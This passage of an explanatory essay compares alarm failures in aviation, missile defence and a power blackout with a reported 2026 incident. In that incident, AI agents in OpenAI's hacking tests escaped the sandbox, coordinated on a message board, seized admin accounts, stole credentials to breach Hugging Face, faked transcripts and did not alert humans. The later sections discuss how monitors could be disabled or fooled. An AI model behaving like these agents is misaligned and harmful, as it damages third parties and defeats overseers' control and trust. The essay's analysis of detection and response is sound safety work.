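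The NTSB recommended that manufacturers test pilots' responses with all the alerts a failure would produce, and called for displays that help pilots identify the most important problem. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once for each high reading, and leave pilots enough control to overcome it. Regulators also required simulator training. US airlines could fly the 737 MAX again from November 2020, 20 months after the grounding. Designers of other alarms can apply the NTSB's criticism by measuring response times during the whole failure, because an alarm that takes four seconds to understand alone may take much longer when it arrives with three others.

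### The flight before, and other missing comparisons

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, switched off the stabiliser motor and flew on to Jakarta. Investigators reconstructed the flight because the aircraft crashed the next morning. If the airline had found and replaced the faulty sensor overnight, the episode would have remained an entry in a maintenance log. Recoveries with no subsequent crash are missing from accident reports, so the reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

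Investigators also know which warning turned out to matter, so the 97 emails at Knight are easy to pick out in hindsight. To judge the staff fairly for missing them, one would need to know how many other automated emails they received that morning and how many similar messages had turned out not to matter in the past.

In the F/A-18 case, the Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it decided he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley accused the board of hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that people should have seen it coming, and replied that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The evidence may well have been there, but an officer expecting a ballistic missile might not have been able to pick it out in the time available. The Army could test this by showing other officers the same displays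 without telling them the outcome and counting how many abort the missile.

Hawley's own account needs the same caution. He had warned the Army in 1992 about using Patriot's automatic mode, and he reports that one of the investigators later told him his paper "predicted everything that happened". The warning was sensible, and tests had supported it. But people remember the warnings that came true, and nobody has collected the similar warnings about systems that never had an accident, so his success is only weak evidence that such predictions are reliable.

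These limits matter less for a finding about how a failure can happen. The blackout inquiry could establish that an alarm program can stall without its operators knowing, even without a failure rate. Any other control room can check for that weakness by stopping its alarm program during a drill and timing how long the operators take to notice.

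## The AI agent incidents of 2026

FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio received no warning because their alarm program had stalled. OpenAI's alarms did work, going off three times over one set of tests in the summer of 2026, and staff investigated each time. Between the second and third alarms, AI agents in those tests broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it ended.

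The tests used ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, meaning machines closed off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents could still fetch software packages from an internal store. Some of their tasks may have been impossible, since 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

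The times below are in UTC and come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the agents' side of the incident from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. The three investigators did the work for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their agreed scope excluded how OpenAI detected and responded to the incident, so the alarm times come from OpenAI's own account. CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI brought in, helped validate OpenAI's main findings.

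### A sighting in May

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found the note and left their own, and by 26 May agents were also using the store to get onto the internet. Around then, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the store as a message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

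Nearly six weeks later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board or what it meant. OpenAI does not say which team saw it or whom they told. It says such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which plausibly explains why the leaders did not know. A researcher who sees agents swapping notes may treat it as cheating, a familiar nuisance in training, while a security engineer would be more likely to see an uncontrolled channel between machines that are supposed to be separate.

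A better monitor would not have helped much here, because people had already noticed. They needed a rule that told them whom to call.

### The alarm of 27 June

On the evening of 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package store. The next day, a Saturday, a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

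OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. One likely difficulty is that a hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking, so whoever investigates an alarm can easily attribute it to the test. Air traffic controllers can safely dismiss many alerts because they already know what the aircraft are doing. At OpenAI, however, knowing that a test had caused the alarm did not establish whether the agents had stayed within the test's limits.

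The responders also appear to have missed the administrator takeover, which OpenAI says it found only in July. The agents kept their access for another eight days and became able to run their own commands on the store.

### An outage raises the second alarm

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the store. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm the next day, and this time responders found the unauthorised administrator account. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt store running by 1:16 a.m. on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening a security incident. They also blocked the routes the agents had used. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

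The work on the software fault was quick. But the responders in June had known about the message board and the leaders in July did not, so the leaders had now missed the same information twice. The rebuild closed particular routes but did not change the agents' tendency to look for new ones.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the new experiments involved at least tens of thousands of agents. The earliest runs in their collection began at about 9 p.m. on 7 July. Agents reached the internet three hours later, at 12:06 a.m., and were leaving each other messages again by the following afternoon. A trial restart with a few hundred agents, and someone monitoring the store for a day, might have exposed the problem while it was small. But a trial of that size could also have missed it, because agents were more likely to find the board when many ran together.

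### What a simple count could have shown

The agents' main message board filled up quickly. Within three hours of its first post it held 1,188 messages from 53 agents, not counting files. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents wrote each message as the name of a new folder in the package store, so a monitor could have counted new folders without interpreting the messages. This would have been no more complex than the engineering firm's count of deletions. Setting a threshold for alerts would require knowing the store's normal traffic, which OpenAI has not disclosed. But the investigators inspected the other entries in the same part of the store and thought that fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use.

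An alarm for unusual volume was a fairly obvious precaution, even without hindsight, because the agents' traffic had crashed the store only days earlier.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. At 4:35 a.m. the next day, a Saturday, an agent uploaded a harmful file to Hugging Face. Three minutes later, one of the company's servers disclosed secrets in response. The stolen credentials were on the board by 5:04 a.m. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack.

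At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the ones coordinating the attack. Nobody has explained why, but Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an AI model that separates security signals from everyday noise. The company noticed the intrusion when it connected several signals. The disclosure does not give the time of the earliest signal, but it says the intruder spread through the company's systems over a weekend. It also says the company has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend paging had been slower.

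The attack on Hugging Face involved too many actions to understand just by reading a log. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 17,600 actions over four and a half days, while The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports about the same number over two and a half. The accounts may count from different starting points. Depending on the period used, the agents averaged one action every 12 to 22 seconds.

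Hugging Face used AI models to analyse the log, but the commercial ones it tried first blocked the requests, which contained real attack code, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and says it finished in hours what would usually take days. It advises others to have such a model ready beforehand. A drill with realistic attack logs would reveal the same problem before a real incident.

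### Two companies with matching evidence

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's responders connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July. After another alarm, they had searched files the agents had stored with an outside service and found Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that it had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

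If the companies had compared server names on 17 July, they might have found the link three days sooner, though it isn't clear whether Hugging Face had found the name by then. Still, a company that runs autonomous agents could reasonably check its own logs whenever a firm its agents might contact reports an automated attack.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The third alarm concerned agents inside OpenAI's own systems. They ran on a different model but used keys that the earlier agents had left in the package store.

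| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 p.m. | A security tool raises an alarm about unusual account activity. |
| 2:43 p.m. | Agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. |
| 3:59 p.m. | Agents gain full control of an underlying server. |
| 4:48 p.m. | An agent creates an administrator account. |
| 5:34 p.m. | Agents solve one of the test's actual tasks. |
| 5:37 p.m. | Responders begin stopping the runs. |
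| 12:55 a.m. (20 July) | Responders delete the administrator account. |

The alarm came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The company does not say when a person saw it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay of five hours and 34 minutes went to noticing the alarm, understanding it and deciding what to do. If nobody was awake to see the alarm, OpenAI needed it to page someone, whereas if staff spent the morning debating what it meant, they needed a rule for acting while unsure.

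The stop command did not complete the shutdown. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They also disabled 311 parts of the store that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work on the main model's family had been shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still running. OpenAI could not switch everything off at once because it did not have a complete list of what was running.

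### None of the agents told a person

The agents could have warned OpenAI themselves. Wijk and colleagues searched the agents' transcripts for any that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six such agents, none of which alerted a human.

Some of these agents wrote that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to do it. One noticed what it called a massive security breach and reasoned, "We can notify? No user." Another posted a warning on the message board, where only other agents would read it.

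The transcripts do not show whether a reporting channel would have changed this. In the earlier experiment with impossible programming tasks, GPT-5 cheated far less when it had a way to flag the problem. The ExploitGym agents had a similar motive, since 93% of the tasks discussed on the board had never been solved by any model. But many of the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway. A reporting channel seems more likely to help an agent that is stuck than one that has found hundreds of others to work with.

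The agents built warning systems for each other. One program posted regular messages so that others on the board would know its machine had been reset if the messages stopped. Some agents set up tripwires to detect the software that would grade their work, triggered them by accident, and apologised for the false alarms. Agents also used "hold" and "veto" messages to stop one another. One agent used a timeout default that treated silence as permission. It announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when there were none.

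Inviting a veto could work when somebody answered. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea.

### OpenAI's 30-minute procedure

OpenAI has since expanded its use of monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, along with the actions it takes. The new procedure, as OpenAI describes it, has four parts:

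- After a monitor finds worrying activity, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. This is a goal, not a guarantee.
- The most severe alarms, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. That person can end the experiment.
- If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
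- OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page within a short time.

On 27 June, the run continued because staff did not think it needed to stop. Under the new pause rule, uncertainty is enough reason to pause. However, the word "false" in the rule is ambiguous. The June alarm was true, since agents were sweeping the network, but staff judged the activity acceptable. A strict reading of the rule would still require a pause in that case because the alarm was not false, but a tired responder might read "false" as "nothing to worry about" and let the run continue.

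The company is also defining which kinds of behaviour require escalation, which teams must take part, and who may pause an activity or allow it to resume. These definitions address the failure in May more directly than the time limits do. Control over who can approve a restart may matter just as much, because the agents broke into Hugging Face after OpenAI had stopped the tests, fixed a fault and resumed testing.

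### Would an hour have been fast enough?

Allowing 30 minutes to notify someone and another 30 for them to decide, a pause would come an hour after each event. The record shows what a pause at that point would have prevented, assuming the monitor recognised each event immediately and the pause took effect at once.

| Start of the hour | End of the hour | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet after the rebuild (8 July, 12:06 a.m.) | 1:06 a.m. | Stops them three days before they breach Hugging Face |
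| An agent shares working Hugging Face logins (10 July, 9:41 a.m.) | 10:41 a.m. | Stops them about 18 hours before the breach |
| An agent uploads the harmful file (11 July, 4:35 a.m.) | 5:35 a.m. | Comes 31 minutes after agents share the stolen credentials |
| OpenAI's security tool raises an alarm (19 July, 12:03 p.m.) | 1:03 p.m. | Stops them an hour and 40 minutes before they read the secrets |

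On 11 July, the agent shared the credentials 29 minutes after the upload. A notification that took the full 30 minutes allowed by its goal would have arrived a minute after that. When an agent acts that fast, software has to block it before a person looks. The hour is useful only if the monitor recognises one of the earlier, slower steps.

Pausing the agents at OpenAI would also have left their programs running on Hugging Face's servers. One of these programs checked for new commands every five seconds. With the agents paused, it would probably have received none, but someone at Hugging Face would still have had to find and remove it.

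How much the procedure disrupts research depends on how many false alarms it produces, and OpenAI's report doesn't include that number. Suppose an experiment has 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly sends a page about one in 1,000 of them. Those 20 pages would take ten hours to investigate at half an hour each, and could interrupt the experiment several times. Researchers would soon ask for a higher threshold, and might be right to. The report also doesn't include response times under the new procedure. OpenAI could measure them by planting a harmless message board in a test run early one Sunday and timing how long it takes to stop the run.

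### The claim of a day's warning

OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face if it had been running at the time. That timing is possible because agents had reached the internet 76 hours before the breach and broken into a third party's test program on another company's cloud service 44 hours before it.

The claim has not yet been tested on a new incident. OpenAI improved its methods for finding this behaviour after studying this one, so the monitor had an advantage it won't have next time. The company doesn't publish how many harmless runs the same settings would have flagged. Paging responders also doesn't ensure that the agent is stopped, as their response on 27 June showed.

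OpenAI reports two other checks after the event. Its automatic reviewer for customers' coding agents would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. In preliminary experiments, the instructions used in its products cut attempts to compromise other systems to under 1% of their previous rate. Both results are encouraging, but neither check measured how people respond to a warning. A fairer test of the reviewer would mix ordinary runs with old ones it had not helped to explain, and send its alarms to staff who don't know which runs are which.

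### Alarms within the agents' reach

The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them. But agents that can obtain such credentials may be able to disable the monitoring, leaving their operators unaware of a problem, as FirstEnergy's were.

Agents can also tamper with the record a monitor reads. The ExploitGym agents wrongly assumed that the software marking their work would check their transcripts for cheating, so they looked for ways to fake the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found faked commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. One showed a harmless command that had never run. All the fakes they found were small tests, although larger ones would have been harder to detect.

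OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless the monitors use a different log from the transcripts OpenAI supplied, and the company should explain whether they do. If the monitors depend on the same record, they need a second source that the agent can't alter, such as a separate machine's log of network traffic.

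The agents' written reasoning was a better source because they described their plans openly in it. A chain-of-thought monitor can make good use of such reasoning for as long as models remain this open.

The choice of AI model for the monitor matters too. The investigators had so much text to analyse that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that its analysis was misleading elsewhere. Someone answering a page at night would not have time to check the model's work by hand, as the investigators did for some of it.

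OpenAI now plans several overlapping but independent controls, and automated tests of whether its alarms still work. This is the right direction, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warn better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Who noticed first

The following table sets the stages of the OpenAI case beside two other incidents described earlier.

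| Incident | Who noticed first | Time to notice | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board, May | A team at OpenAI | About two weeks | The board stayed in use for nearly six more weeks |
| Takeover of the package store, 26 June | OpenAI's security tool, which detected the port sweep | About a day | The run continued, and the store went offline eight days later |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection | Three days at most | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
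| Intrusion into OpenAI's systems, 19 July | OpenAI's security tool | Not known | Responders began stopping runs after five and a half hours |
| Deletion of Summer Yue's email, February | The user | While it was happening | She stopped it by running to her computer |
| Deletion of 48,218 files | The agent, which reported it | After it had finished | Nobody could stop it in time |

In June, faster detection would have saved OpenAI at most a day, while a decision to stop after the alarm would have saved eight. By contrast, the file deletion was over before anyone could have decided to stop it. An organisation that runs both kinds of agent needs automatic blocking for fast failures and people with clear authority to stop slow ones.

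These are only a few incidents, and the times come largely from the organisations involved. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to the terms OpenAI had set and called for the kind of access the NTSB has after a crash. The investigators praised OpenAI's openness and acknowledged that a harsher report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. Accident investigators with legal powers don't have to weigh criticism against future access, and they could also have asked the on-call staff why they let the run continue on 27 June.
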